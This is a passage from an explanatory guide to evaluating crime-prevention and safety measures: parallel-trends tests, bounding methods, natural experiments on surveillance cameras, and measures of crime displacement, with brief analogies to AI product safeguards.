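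*Pre-test with Caution* (Roth, 2022) examined how common this problem is in economics. Of 70 papers with event-study graphs in three leading journals, 12 had the data and results needed for the analysis. For each, Roth calculated how steep a steady difference in trends would have to be for the usual test to detect it 80 per cent of the time. The bias from such a trend was often about as large as the effect the paper had reported, and sometimes larger. In the worst case, with a trend the test would detect half the time, the 95 per cent confidence interval had only a 24 per cent chance of containing the true effect. The sample is small, and if journals favour papers whose earlier trends look parallel, weak tests may be more common in it than in economics research as a whole.

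Passing the test can make the remaining bias worse. If crime in the treated area was already falling relative to the comparison area, the test is most likely to miss this when the last count before the cameras was unusually high by chance, because a high count hides the decline. That count is also the baseline for the "after" comparison, so it exaggerates the fall that follows. In Roth's simulations, the bias for most of the papers was larger among results that passed the test than among all results. For the first period after a measure, it could be twice as large.

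A contributor to the World Bank's *Development Impact* blog argues that ten earlier periods of data are more reassuring than a few, because a difference in trends has had more chances to appear. This is true of slow trends, but less so of measures adopted in a hurry. Roth gives the example of Covid-19, where parallel trends in the years before 2019 would have been of little use. The town's thefts were perfectly steady for four years before the spike, but those years could not have shown whether the spike would pass.

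### Why matching on earlier incidents can backfire

A comparison area with the same recent count as the treated area can mislead if it is a different kind of place, as in the village car park example. The health policy researchers Jamie Daw and Laura Hatfield showed in 2018 that matching on earlier counts can even create bias where there was none.

Suppose the treated areas have a steady average of 14 incidents a month and the comparison areas have a steady average of 10. Comparing the change in each group works, since neither average would change without the measure. But suppose an evaluator tries to make the groups more alike by keeping only the comparison areas that had 14 incidents last month. Most of these areas were having a bad month, and if half of their excess persists, they will average 12 the next month. The treated areas will stay at 14, so a measure with no effect will appear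 to have added two incidents.

Matching works if all the areas come from the same population. Suppose the areas average 10 and the council chose the ones that happened to reach 14. Without any measure, both those areas and their matched comparison areas would fall to 12, so comparing them removes the bias. Counts from several earlier months would show whether the treated areas had usually been at 14 or had just risen to it, which a single month's counts cannot show.

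Two groups do not need to be matched just because they differ. Zeldow and Hatfield (2021), in *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference-in-differences studies*, simulated cases where a group's characteristics change over time and others where the effect of a fixed characteristic changes. For example, a car park without a fence may always have more thefts than one with a fence, and subtraction removes this constant difference. But if a gang that specialises in unfenced car parks moves into the area, the fence starts to affect the trend in thefts as well as the level.

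*Effectiveness of multidisciplinary team case management*, an English study of extra care for high-risk patients, matched 2,049 patients to 2,049 others because the groups' earlier trends were not parallel without matching. It sensibly matched them on the characteristics that had led practices to recruit the patients. But when researchers choose a comparison group to make the earlier trends parallel, those trends are no longer independent evidence that the later ones would have stayed parallel without the measure.

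### Putting bounds on the answer

Instead of deciding whether trends were parallel, a researcher can ask how far from parallel they would have to be to overturn the result. Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, offer a way to do this, building on earlier work by Manski and Pepper. They assume that the difference in trends after the measure is at most M times the largest one seen before it:

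|difference in trends after| ≤ M × largest |difference in trends before|

Suppose researchers use difference-in-differences to estimate that cameras prevented 8 thefts a month. Before the cameras, the gap between the two areas had never changed by more than 3 thefts from one month to the next. If the gap could have changed by up to 3 thefts without them (M = 1), the cameras prevented between 5 and 11 thefts in their first month. If it could have changed by up to twice that (M = 2), the cameras prevented between 2 and 14. The range includes zero once M reaches 8 ÷ 3, or about 2.7. Readers can then judge whether the areas might have diverged nearly three times as fast as they ever had before.

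The range also has to allow for chance. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) points out that the range widens when the earlier trends are uncertain. By contrast, noisier data make a conventional test easier to pass. For causes that change gradually, Rambachan and Roth suggest limiting how sharply the difference in trends can bend, rather than how large it can be.

The reliability of these bounds depends on the earlier periods used to calculate them. *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) warns that if the earlier differences are small and the later one is not, the range will be narrow and wrong. This can happen after a spike, as in the chatbot example. Suppose the gap between the two products had never changed by more than one dangerous answer a month until the jump of 8. If the company includes the jump, M = 1 gives a range from −15.6 to +0.4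 around the estimate of −7.6. This range contains the true effect of −2 and correctly shows that the company can't tell whether the safeguard works.

If the company instead drops the spike month as an outlier, its estimate is +0.4 and the largest earlier change is 1. Allowing for two months of drift gives a range of −1.6 to +2.4, which excludes the true effect. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) has a variant that uses the average of the earlier differences instead of the largest. That would also be risky here, because with nine changes of 1 and one of 8, the average is 1.7 and the range around −7.6 is −9.3 to −5.9.

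Including the spike and using the largest difference is therefore safer for measures adopted after a spike. The bias, (r − 1)s, exceeds s only if the shock more than doubles, so M = 1 covers all but the fastest-growing problems. The resulting range will often be too wide to be useful, but narrowing it requires evidence about r.

### Street lights in Leeds

The study of new street lamps in Leeds shows how an evaluator can avoid much of this difficulty when a measure arrives in stages. Marchant and Norman learned from the lighting engineers that the contractor had worked outwards from two depots in whatever order was convenient, without regard to crime, so a spike in crime in an area did not bring the new lamps there any sooner. At any moment some areas had all their new lamps, some had a few and some had none, so each area could serve as a comparison for the others.

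Their model gave every area its own curved trend and adjusted for months and public holidays. They also compared crime after dark with crime in daylight in the same area and week, which removes the effect of anything that influences both equally, such as a change in the number of active offenders. If better lamps also reduced daytime crime, as Farrington and Welsh suggested, this comparison would understate the benefit. But day and night crime together rose by an estimated 3 per cent, with an interval from 0 to 6 per cent, so there is no sign that the comparison missed a benefit.

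The result depends somewhat on the shape of the trend. The 2 per cent rise comes from Marchant and Norman's main model, which used a sixth-degree polynomial, a curve that can bend up to five times. A fifth-degree polynomial gave a statistically significant rise of 5 per cent, but they preferred the sixth-degree curve because it fitted better. Adding the previous week's crime to the main model, to deal with autocorrelation, gave a rise of 3 per cent. None of these results is close to the fall the council had expected.

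They also lodged their plan with three outside academics before starting the analysis, and published the data. The plan left the degree of the polynomial open, but other researchers can check how much that choice matters using the data. This is particularly useful because Marchant declared a concern about light pollution, and Norman declared one about public money going to unproven schemes.

Finer data made the Leeds estimate much more precise. Marchant's earlier study, *Have new street lighting schemes reduced crime in London?*, used seven yearly counts from 32 areas, only six of which got new lamps during the period. Its interval ran from a 13 per cent fall in crime to an 11 per cent rise, more than twice as wide as the one for Leeds.

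### Traffic cameras in a Chinese city

Machine-learning traffic cameras are a harder case, because officials choose where to put them. Cheng, Dong and Pang (2025), in *Automated Enforcement and Traffic Safety*, studied 1,564 road intersections in a large city in southern China over the 36 months from 2014 to 2016. Some got advanced cameras, which analyse live video and can recognise up to 30 kinds of traffic violation, while others got conventional ones, which detect only red-light running and wrong-way driving. The comparison group was intersections that got their cameras between 2017 and 2021. These are probably more similar to the treated intersections than places that never got a camera, since officials eventually chose them too.

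Cheng and colleagues found 8.3 per cent fewer accidents within 100 metres after advanced cameras were installed, relative to the comparison intersections. Conventional cameras had no clear effect on the total number of accidents. The 8.3 per cent figure is rough and probably too low, because the study used the logarithm of one plus the number of accidents as its outcome. Most intersections had less than one accident a month, and adding one to such small numbers makes a given percentage fall look smaller.

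The raw figures look a lot like regression to the mean. Intersections that later got advanced cameras started with more accidents than the comparison group, and their accidents fell. Intersections that later got conventional cameras started with fewer accidents than the comparison group, and their accidents rose. Chance alone could produce this pattern if officials had chosen sites by their recent accident counts.

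Cheng and colleagues have several reasons to think that police did not choose camera sites because of recent accidents. Police officials said they planned sites long in advance, mainly by the density of the road network and whether a place already had a camera, and lacked the means to analyse accident data for this purpose. Past accidents did not significantly predict where cameras would go next. The gap between treated and comparison intersections also did not change significantly in the months before installation, though it should have risen if police had chosen sites because of recent accidents. Roth's warning applies to that last test, but the fall in accidents also lasted beyond the first months.

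Comparing types of accident provides another check. Conventional cameras did reduce accidents caused by the two violations they can detect. Neither kind of camera had a significant effect on accidents caused by drunk or unlicensed drivers, whom cameras cannot recognise. Regression to the mean should have affected those accidents as well, although a small change would be hard to detect if they were rare.

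Cheng and colleagues also addressed a problem caused by staggered installation. An ordinary regression partly compares intersections that have just got a camera with others that already have one. If accidents near the older cameras are still falling because the cameras' effect is still growing, the new cameras will look less effective than they are. One of several newer methods that avoid such comparisons gave an estimate of a 14.9 per cent reduction, instead of 8.3 per cent. Its standard error was almost three times as large, so the two results are compatible.

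## Finding cameras that were not placed in response to crime

The methods described so far try to correct for a council's reasons for choosing its sites. An evaluator can avoid much of that work by finding cases where something unrelated to crime determined which places got cameras, or which got them first.

Suppose the council can afford cameras for only four of the eight car parks that averaged 16 thefts in a bad year and usually have 10. It draws lots to choose the four, and the cameras prevent a fifth of thefts. The next year, the four with cameras average 8 thefts and the other four average 10. The cameras seem to have halved theft if that year is compared with the bad year, but comparing the two groups gives the correct 20 per cent. All eight car parks had been unlucky, so thefts would have fallen to 10 in both groups without cameras. The council can still pick the eight because of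 their thefts, as long as it chooses at random which of them get cameras.

With only eight car parks, one group could easily get the worse sites by chance. SNS's *What Is the Effect of Police Interventions and Surveillance Cameras on Crime?* (2024), a research summary from Sweden, explains that randomised experiments are often impossible in practice, so researchers also look for natural experiments, in which circumstances happen to resemble a lottery.

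If a transport company wants cameras in all its stations but the permits arrive slowly and in an arbitrary order, researchers can use the stations still waiting to estimate what would have happened in the others without cameras. The order may be related to a station's usual level of crime, because difference-in-differences removes constant gaps between stations, but it must not be related to how crime would have changed without the cameras.

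An evaluator who claims that cameras were installed in an arbitrary order should find out who set the order, what those people knew about recent crime and what caused any delays. Recent rises in crime should not predict which places got cameras first. Delays can be related to crime unintentionally, for instance if large stations need more complicated permits and crime there is changing for unrelated reasons. The evaluator also has to check that no extra guards or lighting came with the cameras, because an arbitrary order cannot separate the effects of measures introduced together. Even after these checks, nobody can be completely certain that the timing was unrelated to crime, as Alexandrie says of natural experiments on cameras.

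### Swedish stations and football grounds

Stockholm's transport authority installed cameras in all its underground stations between late 2006 and the end of 2008. Staff told Priks that they wanted passengers to feel safer, partly through better fire safety, and were not responding to a rise in crime. They began with some stations with only one exit and requested no particular order for the rest. Permits took between 48 and 184 days. Priks compared daily police reports per passenger at 97 stations from 2004 to 2009.

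Across the whole network, the cameras had no clear effect. At the 17 stations in the city centre, crime fell by about 25 per cent, or almost 34 crimes per station a year. Pickpocketing there fell by about 23 per cent, while assaults and drug offences showed no clear change. Robbery seemed to fall by 60 per cent, but the city-centre data included only 271 robberies, and the effect disappeared when Priks analysed all the stations together.

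The city-centre result depends partly on how the stations are grouped and weighted. An earlier draft, *The Effect of Surveillance Cameras on Crime* (Priks, 2009), reported a fall in crime of about 20 per cent in "busy stations". In the published version, giving more weight to stations with more passengers lowers the estimated reduction from 0.029 to 0.015 crimes a day per 10,000 passengers.

Priks tested whether crime influenced when cameras were installed. Among city-centre stations, the amount of crime in 2004 was not correlated with the installation date, but crime in 2004 is a poor guide to spikes two or three years later. Priks also tested false installation dates up to 18 months before the real ones and found no statistically significant changes. However, the estimated reduction for one false date was 0.052, compared with 0.036 for the real date, and was still not significant. The test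 was so imprecise that it could have missed an earlier change as large as the estimated effect, a problem Roth found with similar tests in economics. The staff's account of how they set the order is better evidence of what determined the timing.

Swedish football provides a second case. Before the 2000 season, the Swedish Football Association gave every ground in the top league two years to install cameras. An official said the association was catching up with European safety standards, not responding to worse crowd behavior. Permits usually took 30 to 90 days, but one took 413, and cable and equipment suppliers caused further delays. *Do Surveillance Cameras Affect Unruly Behavior?* (Priks, 2014) used referees' reports from 1,273 matches to count how often spectators threw coins, bottles and other objects onto the pitch.

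There were 0.26 such incidents per match without cameras, and Priks estimates that cameras reduced them by about 65 per cent. The referees did not use the cameras when writing their reports, so better detection could not have raised the count. The estimate is uncertain because only 211 matches took place without cameras, with about 55 incidents in total. The estimate stayed about the same when Priks compared only the last few matches before the cameras were introduced with the first few after, but it was no longer statistically significant in the smallest samples.

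### Hot spots in Medellín and San Francisco

Officials in Medellín, Colombia, chose their camera sites because of crime. In early 2013 they used police records to pick 587 hot spots, without ranking them. Each site needed permits from the planning office and the traffic authority, and from the environmental authority if a tree was in the way. It also needed power, an internet connection and a contractor. By April 2015 the city had installed cameras at 448 of the sites, and the other 139 had to wait until 2018.

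Gómez, Mejía and Tobón (2020), in *The Deterrent Effect of Surveillance Cameras on Crime*, divided the areas around the sites into 22,571 squares, each 70 metres across. They compared squares within 120 metres of a working camera with squares more than 300 metres from one. They made these comparisons only within the same district and month, because most of the early cameras went to the city centre. Crime within range of the cameras fell by 19 per cent, with property crime down 17 per cent and violent crime down 26 per cent. Because each square had so little crime, the overall fall amounted to about 67 fewer crimes a month in the whole city.

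The comparison squares included ordinary streets as well as hot spots still waiting for cameras, so this was not quite a lottery among hot spots. If officials had picked some sites after a year when crime happened to be unusually high, crime there would have fallen back relative to ordinary streets even without cameras. But much of that fall would have come soon after officials chose the sites in early 2013, before most of the cameras were installed. Gómez and colleagues looked for such a decline in the months before installation and found none.

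San Francisco is a weaker natural experiment because a city law allowed cameras only in places "experiencing substantial crime", and officials picked places with a lot of violence. CITRIS's *San Francisco Community Safety Camera Program* (2008), an evaluation by University of California researchers, used 59,706 police reports to compare changes in crime at different distances from the cameras. Property crime within 100 feet fell by 24 per cent, entirely through a drop in thefts such as pickpocketing and stealing from cars. The researchers found no effect on violent crime, which the city had mainly wanted to reduce.

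Alexandrie, who included this study in a review of natural experiments, acknowledges that it contains no argument that the placement of the cameras was unrelated to crime. Still, regression to the mean is not a very good explanation of the result. The officials had chosen the sites for their violence, so violent crime should have fallen back most, but it did not fall near the cameras. Neither did property crime in private places, where the cameras could not see.

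### A randomised trial in Washington's car parks

The randomised car-park trial in Alexandrie's review took place at Washington Metro stations. La Vigne and Lowry (2011), in *Evaluation of Camera Use to Prevent Crime in Commuter Parking Facilities*, matched 50 car parks into 25 pairs with similar capacity, layout and crime in the surrounding area. (Alexandrie's table lists 100 car parks, probably because the trial's own summary refers to 50 pairs.) In each pair, one randomly chosen car park got cameras at its exits and signs warning drivers that their number plates were being recorded.

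Over the following year, car crime rose in both groups, from 21.0 to 24.0 incidents a month in the car parks with cameras and from 28.4 to 32.5 in the others. The relative effect is:

(21.0 × 32.5) ÷ (24.0 × 28.4) = 1.00

The trial therefore detected no effect from the cameras. If the variance is twice what the Poisson formula gives, as Farrington and colleagues found for the English schemes, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.73 to 1.37. That includes a 27 per cent reduction in car crime, about as large as the one in central Stockholm. La Vigne and Lowry had designed the trial to detect a 55 per cent reduction, because earlier studies of security in car parks had reported falls of 50 to 100 per cent. The trial is good evidence against an effect that large, at least from cameras like these.

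The cameras were also unusually weak. They took still pictures of cars leaving, and each car park had one real camera and two dummies. Nobody could watch the pictures from a control room, and the transit police had disbanded their car theft unit shortly before the trial began. At some stations, the police records did not show which car park a crime had happened in, so La Vigne and Lowry divided the crimes among the car parks according to each one's past share. This could have hidden part of an effect, but leaving those car parks out did not change the result.

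### How precise the results are

Alexandrie's review covers all of these studies, though it uses an early draft of the Medellín study. It also covers a study of street cameras in Montevideo and a randomised trial in 25 American shops, where cameras in the aisles reduced the theft of razor blades by 73 per cent. Alexandrie warns that the shop trial had counting errors and that some shops may have dropped out.

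The table compares the results for which a rough interval can be worked out.

| Setting | What changed | Estimated change | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm, 97 underground stations | All crime per passenger | +2% | −18% to +22% |
| Stockholm, 17 city-centre stations | All crime per passenger | −25% | −46% to −7% |
| Swedish football, 13 grounds | Objects thrown | −65% | −100% to −9% |
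| Medellín, 448 street cameras | All crime | −19% | −26% to −11% |
| Washington, 50 car parks | Car crime | 0% | −27% to +37% |
| United States, 25 shops | Razor blade theft | −73% | −81% to −60% |

Alexandrie's main finding is that total crime fell by 24 to 28 per cent in public streets and urban stations, with no benefit in car parks or suburban stations. The range comes from just three studies and describes how much their estimates differed, not how uncertain each one was. Two of the estimates have since become smaller. Medellín's was 24 per cent in the draft Alexandrie used, with no significant change in violent crime, and is now 19. Montevideo's was 28 per cent, and Gómez and colleagues describe the later version as about 20. Stockholm's rose from 20 to 25 between drafts. A researcher's choice of method can therefore change an estimate by more than the four points between 24 and 28.

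Alexandrie also used some judgement in selecting studies for the review, and wrote the detailed inclusion criteria after starting the search. Alexandrie left out two studies suggested by an expert because they gave no reason to think camera placement was unrelated to crime. The San Francisco study gave no such reason either, but it stayed in because an earlier review had counted it. Alexandrie says the main findings do not depend on this decision, and the 24 to 28 per cent range does not include San Francisco.

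Newer studies also find reductions. *Crime and Video Surveillance* tracked city blocks month by month using police reports and 2.2 million emergency calls, and estimates that cameras reduced crime by about 12 per cent overall. This estimate accounts for crime moving to blocks without cameras, so it is not directly comparable with the others. The reduction was concentrated in poor, densely populated areas.

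*Keeping an eye on the villain* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares Chinese cities between 2014 and 2019. Cities with more crime may buy more cameras, so the paper uses what economists call an instrument, a variable that affects camera purchases but has no other effect on crime. The instrument is the presence of camera manufacturers in a city before the cameras went up, since cities with their own manufacturers tend to install more. Crime fell more steeply in cities with denser camera networks, especially crime visible in public. The method would fail if having a manufacturer affected crime in another way, for example if a local electronics industry brought jobs that reduced crime.

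### Why conventional studies found the opposite

The main conventional review at the time, by Welsh and Farrington, found most of the benefit in car parks and no significant effect in city centres or on public transport. Alexandrie's review appears to find the opposite pattern, and gives several possible reasons.

Bias in the conventional studies is one possible explanation for the reversal. It would fit if councils had mostly installed cameras in response to lasting rises in crime in city centres, which would hide a benefit, and to temporary spikes in car parks, which would exaggerate one. But nobody has shown that they did, and regression to the mean cannot explain a fall as large as the one in the Hawkeye car parks.

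A more likely problem in car parks is that owners introduced several measures at once. La Vigne and Lowry list seven earlier projects that reduced car crime by half or more, and most of them combined surveillance with barriers, patrols or other changes. The Washington project added only cameras and signs. If those other measures produced much of the earlier benefit, cameras alone would reduce crime much less, even without regression to the mean.

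Better technology is a weaker explanation. The conventional studies mostly covered older analogue systems, whereas Medellín's cameras had night vision and up to 22× zoom. But theft also fell near San Francisco's cameras, which recorded choppy video in which investigators often could not identify anyone. The advanced traffic cameras that Cheng and colleagues studied did better than conventional ones, but they recognised violations automatically, which is different from giving an operator a sharper picture.

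Differences in live monitoring could explain more of the results, though not all. Nobody watched the cameras in Washington, and they had no detectable effect. In Stockholm, three officers in a call centre could use the cameras to send guards to a crime. Priks suggests that this worked better in the city centre than in the suburbs because guards and police were closer. The same authority ran the same kind of system in both places, so neither the country nor the quality of the cameras can easily explain the difference. Priks gives another possible reason: professional pickpockets work mainly in the centre. The data cannot separate the two explanations.

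San Francisco is the clearest exception, because the city did not allow anyone to monitor its cameras live. Medellín is a partial exception, because it kept 12 operators on each shift while adding cameras, which raised the number of cameras per operator from 32 to 69. Arrests near the new cameras did not increase, and Gómez and colleagues conclude that the cameras deterred people rather than helping the police catch them. Monitoring may still add to the effect. In a trial in Newark, New Jersey, violent crime and disorder fell in camera areas that were randomly assigned extra operators and dedicated patrols. Because these areas received both, the trial does not show the effect of the extra operators alone.

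The difference between countries is hard to test because most of the conventional studies are British and none of the seven studies in Alexandrie's review are. British towns may respond differently because Britain invested heavily in cameras in the 1990s, but only a natural experiment in Britain could show whether they do.

The reversal may also be smaller than it looks. Many of the English results were too imprecise to rule out a reduction as large as the 20 per cent found in Medellín, so the two do not conflict. Alexandrie points out that Priks found no effect across the whole Stockholm network, which is close to the conventional finding for public transport. The evidence against cameras in car parks comes from one trial in which most of the cameras were fake. Together, the studies give fairly good evidence that cameras can reduce theft in busy streets and stations, but much weaker evidence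 that ordinary monitored cameras do nothing in car parks.

### Where cameras are most wanted

A natural experiment measures the effect of cameras in places where the timing of installation was arbitrary, and these can differ from the places where people are demanding cameras. Stockholm put cameras in every station, including quiet ones, and the average effect was close to zero. Installing them only in the centre might have given a city most of the benefit for much less money, while installing them only in troubled suburbs might have given it none.

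Priks uses a simple model to suggest where the football result might carry over. A potential offender chooses how serious an offence to commit, c, so as to maximise:

u(c) − α × m(c, θ) × r

Here u(c) is what the offender gains, m is the chance of being detected, and r is the punishment. The chance of detection rises with θ, how well the cameras cover the place, while α is how much the offender thinks about being caught. Cameras work by raising θ, so they should deter most in enclosed places with clear signs, and among people who plan what they do. If α is close to zero, as it may be in a drunken fight, better coverage has almost no effect. Priks proposed the model to explain results that were already known, so its fit to them is not independent evidence. The model does show why an average effect from one setting may not apply to another.

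In *Cameras are good*, an expert on crime policy argued for cameras along Houston's running trails after several violent attacks there, citing careful studies from several countries that found reductions in crime of 20 to 25 per cent. But those studies mostly covered crowded streets and stations, and they found reductions in theft more consistently than in violence. A long trail is harder to cover, has fewer people on it and may be far from the nearest patrol. Cameras there might still help to identify an attacker, as the expert also argued, but the 20 to 25 per cent figure does not measure that.

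The estimate is harder to apply to a street where crime has recently surged, even if the street is otherwise similar. Medellín's officials chose places with a long record of crime, so 19 per cent is a reasonable guess for another established hot spot. If the surge comes from two gangs fighting over the street, cameras may deter them less than they deter the usual thieves. In San Francisco, for example, the city put cameras in violent areas, but theft was the crime that fell.

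## Checking whether the harm moved

The designs described so far measure what happened to crime where the cameras were, but a council also needs to know what happened elsewhere. Displacement is harm moving to other places, times, methods or systems because of the measure. The opposite is diffusion of benefits, in which harm also falls where the measure does not apply. Thefts fell even in the Surrey car park that the camera did not cover, and Poyner attributed this to diffusion.

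A guide from the US Justice Department's COPS Office argues that offenders who move tend to stay close to places they know, and that career criminals and people paying for an addiction are more likely to move than casual thieves. According to the guide, few studies have tested these ideas. They are still the usual basis for deciding where to look.

### Why the next street is a bad comparison

Evaluators look for displacement in a buffer area, usually a ring of streets around the cameras. They also need a comparison area that the cameras are unlikely to affect because it is far away or behind a river or motorway. The first "after" column below comes from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 48*, and the second reverses the change in the buffer.

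| | Before | After, if some crime moves next door | After, if the benefit spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area with cameras | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| Buffer area | 100 | 110 | 90 |
| Distant comparison area | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The cameras prevented 25 crimes on their own streets in both cases, judged against the distant area. Adding the change in the buffer gives a net reduction of 15 crimes if some crimes moved there and 35 if the benefit spread. An evaluator who used the buffer as the comparison area would reverse these figures, estimating a reduction of 35 if some crimes moved and 15 if the benefit spread.

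The size of the buffer matters too. Ten extra crimes are a 10 per cent rise in a buffer that usually has 100, but they would go unnoticed in a police district that has 2,000, where the rise is only 0.5 per cent. But if the buffer is too small, displaced crimes may fall outside it. To deal with this, Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing*, drew two rings around each of several American housing estates under redevelopment, one reaching 1,000 feet from the site and the other covering the next 1,000 feet.

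### The weighted displacement quotient

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention Activity*, combined the three areas in a single number:

WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

A is the count in the area with cameras, B the count in the buffer and C the count in the comparison area, with 0 for before and 1 for after. In the example where crime moves next door:

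WDQ = (110/100 − 100/100) ÷ (75/100 − 100/100) = 0.10 ÷ −0.25 = −0.4

Multiplying the top and bottom by C₁ turns the top into the number of extra crimes in the buffer and the bottom into minus the number prevented where the cameras are. A quotient of −0.4 therefore means that four extra crimes appeared in the buffer for every ten prevented. If the quotient is below −1, the buffer gained more crimes than the cameras prevented. A positive quotient, such as the +0.4 in the example where the benefit spreads, indicates diffusion.

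Bowers and Johnson attribute displacement to a measure only if crime fell in the target area. Without that condition, the quotient can be badly misleading. If crime rose by the same amount in the target area and the buffer while the comparison area stayed level, the quotient would be +1, which would wrongly suggest that the measure worked and its benefit spread to the buffer.

A spike before the measure can also produce false diffusion. Suppose a gang raises thefts to 300 in the streets that get cameras and to 150 in the buffer, then leaves town. Thefts return to 200 and 100, while a distant comparison area has 200 throughout. The quotient is +0.5, even though the cameras had no effect. As in any other controlled design, the comparison area has to share the spike, but it is difficult to find one that does and is also outside the cameras' influence.

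The quotient also has no usable standard error, because its denominator can be close to zero. *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions* (Wheeler and Ratcliffe, 2018) proposes adding and subtracting the changes instead, with a second comparison area matched to the buffer. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the variance of the result is the sum of all eight counts, two for each of the four areas. In the example, with a fourth area that stays at 100, the net change is −15 and its standard error is 28. The increase of 10 crimes in the buffer is only half its own standard error. Subtraction requires areas with similar counts, and overdispersion would make the result even less certain.

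A quotient may be weak evidence of diffusion, as a project in Lancashire, England, shows. Crime fell from 207 to 110 in the target neighbourhood and from 178 to 157 in the buffer, while it rose from 308 to 318 in the comparison area. The COPS Office guide reports a quotient of 0.41, but these counts give 0.26. Both figures suggest diffusion, but the buffer's own relative effect is 1.17, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.90 to 1.53 by the usual formula. That interval includes 1, which means no effect, so crime in the buffer may not have responded to the project.

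### What camera studies have found

Displacement seems to be less common than critics of cameras often assume. A 2019 review by Piza and colleagues found displacement in 6 of 50 camera studies and diffusion in 15, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Video Surveillance of Public Places*. The COPS Office guide cites a wider review of 102 crime prevention evaluations, which included 572 tests for displacement or diffusion. Signs of displacement appeared in 26 per cent of those tests and signs of diffusion in 27 per cent.

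These are percentages of findings, not of crimes, and many of the studies were too weak to detect a modest shift. Offenders may also have moved to a neighbouring police force's area or to a kind of crime that victims seldom report. But the same weaknesses make diffusion hard to detect, so they don't explain why researchers find diffusion at least as often as displacement.

When cameras do displace crime, they usually displace only part of it. Alexandrie reports that about 15 per cent of the crimes deterred by cameras in Stockholm's underground moved to the areas around the stations. In *Does CCTV displace crime?*, Flight, van Heerwaarden and van Soomeren conclude from earlier research and three schemes in Amsterdam that complete displacement is rare. Gómez and colleagues found neither displacement nor diffusion around the cameras in Medellín.

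One town can show signs of both displacement and diffusion. In *Crime reduction, diffusion and displacement*, Skinns studied 63 cameras that started operating in October 1995 in a northern English town given the pseudonym Redton. The crime counts cover the year before and the year after.

| Area | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town-centre streets with cameras | 2,918 | 2,459 | −16% |
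| Surrounding central district | 6,909 | 6,115 | −11% |
| Residential areas | 4,847 | 4,966 | +2% |
| Shopping areas of four outlying townships | 764 | 999 | +31% |

With the residential areas as the comparison, the quotient is +1.8 for the central district and −0.4 for the townships. An evaluator who checked only a narrow ring around the cameras would have reported a large added benefit and missed the rise in crime further out.

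Neither figure is easy to credit to the cameras. It is hard to believe that the benefit was nearly twice as large outside the cameras' view as inside it, and Skinns suggests that the police may have moved officers from the centre to the outer areas. Out-of-town shops and entertainment were also growing, which could have brought more crime to the townships. In group interviews, young offenders gave little support to the idea that crime had moved there. The fall on the streets with cameras was no larger than expected from the earlier trend, although vehicle crime fell there by nearly half. Skinns added up the areas, including licensed premises in the centre, and estimated a net reduction of 6 per cent, but did not allow for what would have happened without the cameras.

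### Montevideo's changing result

The most worrying finding about displacement came from Montevideo, where police began watching new street cameras in 2013. Alexandrie's review, using a 2016 draft by the economists Ignacio Munyo and Martín Rossi, reported that crime rose enough in unmonitored parts of the city to fully offset the fall near the cameras. If so, the cameras moved crime without reducing the total.

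Later versions of the study do not support the claim that crime moved to unmonitored areas. In *Police-Monitored Cameras and Crime*, Munyo and Rossi (2018) found that crime in the unmonitored areas had fallen by 18 per cent relative to the rest of Uruguay. The abstract of the published article (Munyo and Rossi, 2020) reports no evidence of displacement. The estimated fall of about 20 per cent in monitored areas is the combined effect of cameras and extra patrols, because the police introduced both in the same places.

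The 2018 version shows why the wider effect was hard to estimate. Munyo and Rossi had monthly crime counts for 10,868 street segments, of which 277 had cameras by the end of 2014. Crime on the monitored segments fell by 19 per cent compared with segments that got cameras later, and by 30 per cent compared with the whole city. They suspected that the 19 per cent figure was too low because the later segments were close to the early ones, so criminals avoiding the cameras would have avoided both. This is the buffer problem again, but the difference between the two figures was not statistically significant.

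Munyo and Rossi compared Montevideo with the 18 police jurisdictions outside the capital, which the cameras could not affect. Thefts and robberies fell by 20 per cent in the 10 Montevideo jurisdictions that got cameras and by 18 per cent in the 14 that did not. They interpreted the fall in the areas without cameras as the benefit spreading from the areas with them (diffusion).

The falls in crime are too large for that explanation to be convincing. Once all 10 jurisdictions had cameras, the fall there was about 430 thefts and robberies a month, but the monitored segments had only about 330 a month to begin with. The fall in the other 14 jurisdictions was a further 470 a month. Cameras on 2.5 per cent of the city's street segments would have had to prevent far more crime out of their sight than in it. A simpler explanation is that crime in the capital was already diverging from crime in the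 rest of the country. Munyo and Rossi report a check on earlier trends for the street segments, but not for this comparison.

The same data could not have ruled out complete displacement either. The street-level estimates imply that the cameras prevented roughly 70 to 120 thefts and robberies a month. If all of these had moved to the 14 jurisdictions without cameras, crime there would have risen by less than 5 per cent, but the estimate of 18 per cent has a margin of error of about 13 points in each direction. The Montevideo data are therefore fairly good evidence that crime fell on the monitored streets, but weak evidence about whether or where it moved.

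### When the alternative is another product

Crime can also move between products. Munyo and Rossi cite research on engine immobilisers, which stop a car from starting without its own key. After the European Union introduced them, thefts of new cars fell, but some thieves turned to older cars without the device. An AI safeguard likewise protects one product while others remain available.

Displacement is most likely where somebody wants the harmful result, as a fraudster or hacker does. It is less likely when the harm is accidental, as when a robotaxi blocks an ambulance. But harm can move even without bad intentions if people switch systems. If a chatbot refuses to discuss suicide, a distressed user may turn to one that gives worse advice.

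The nearest well-studied case is Reddit's 2015 ban of two of its user-run forums, one devoted to mocking fat people and the other to racism. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) used more than 100 million posts and comments, and compared the banned forums' users with similar users of other forums. More of the banned forums' users left Reddit than expected. Those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80 per cent, and hate speech did not rise significantly in the forums they moved to.

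Those other forums are a kind of buffer area, and the result is good evidence against displacement within Reddit. The measure of hate speech relied on lists of hateful words drawn from the banned forums, so it could have missed users who changed their vocabulary. It also could not track what people did after leaving Reddit.

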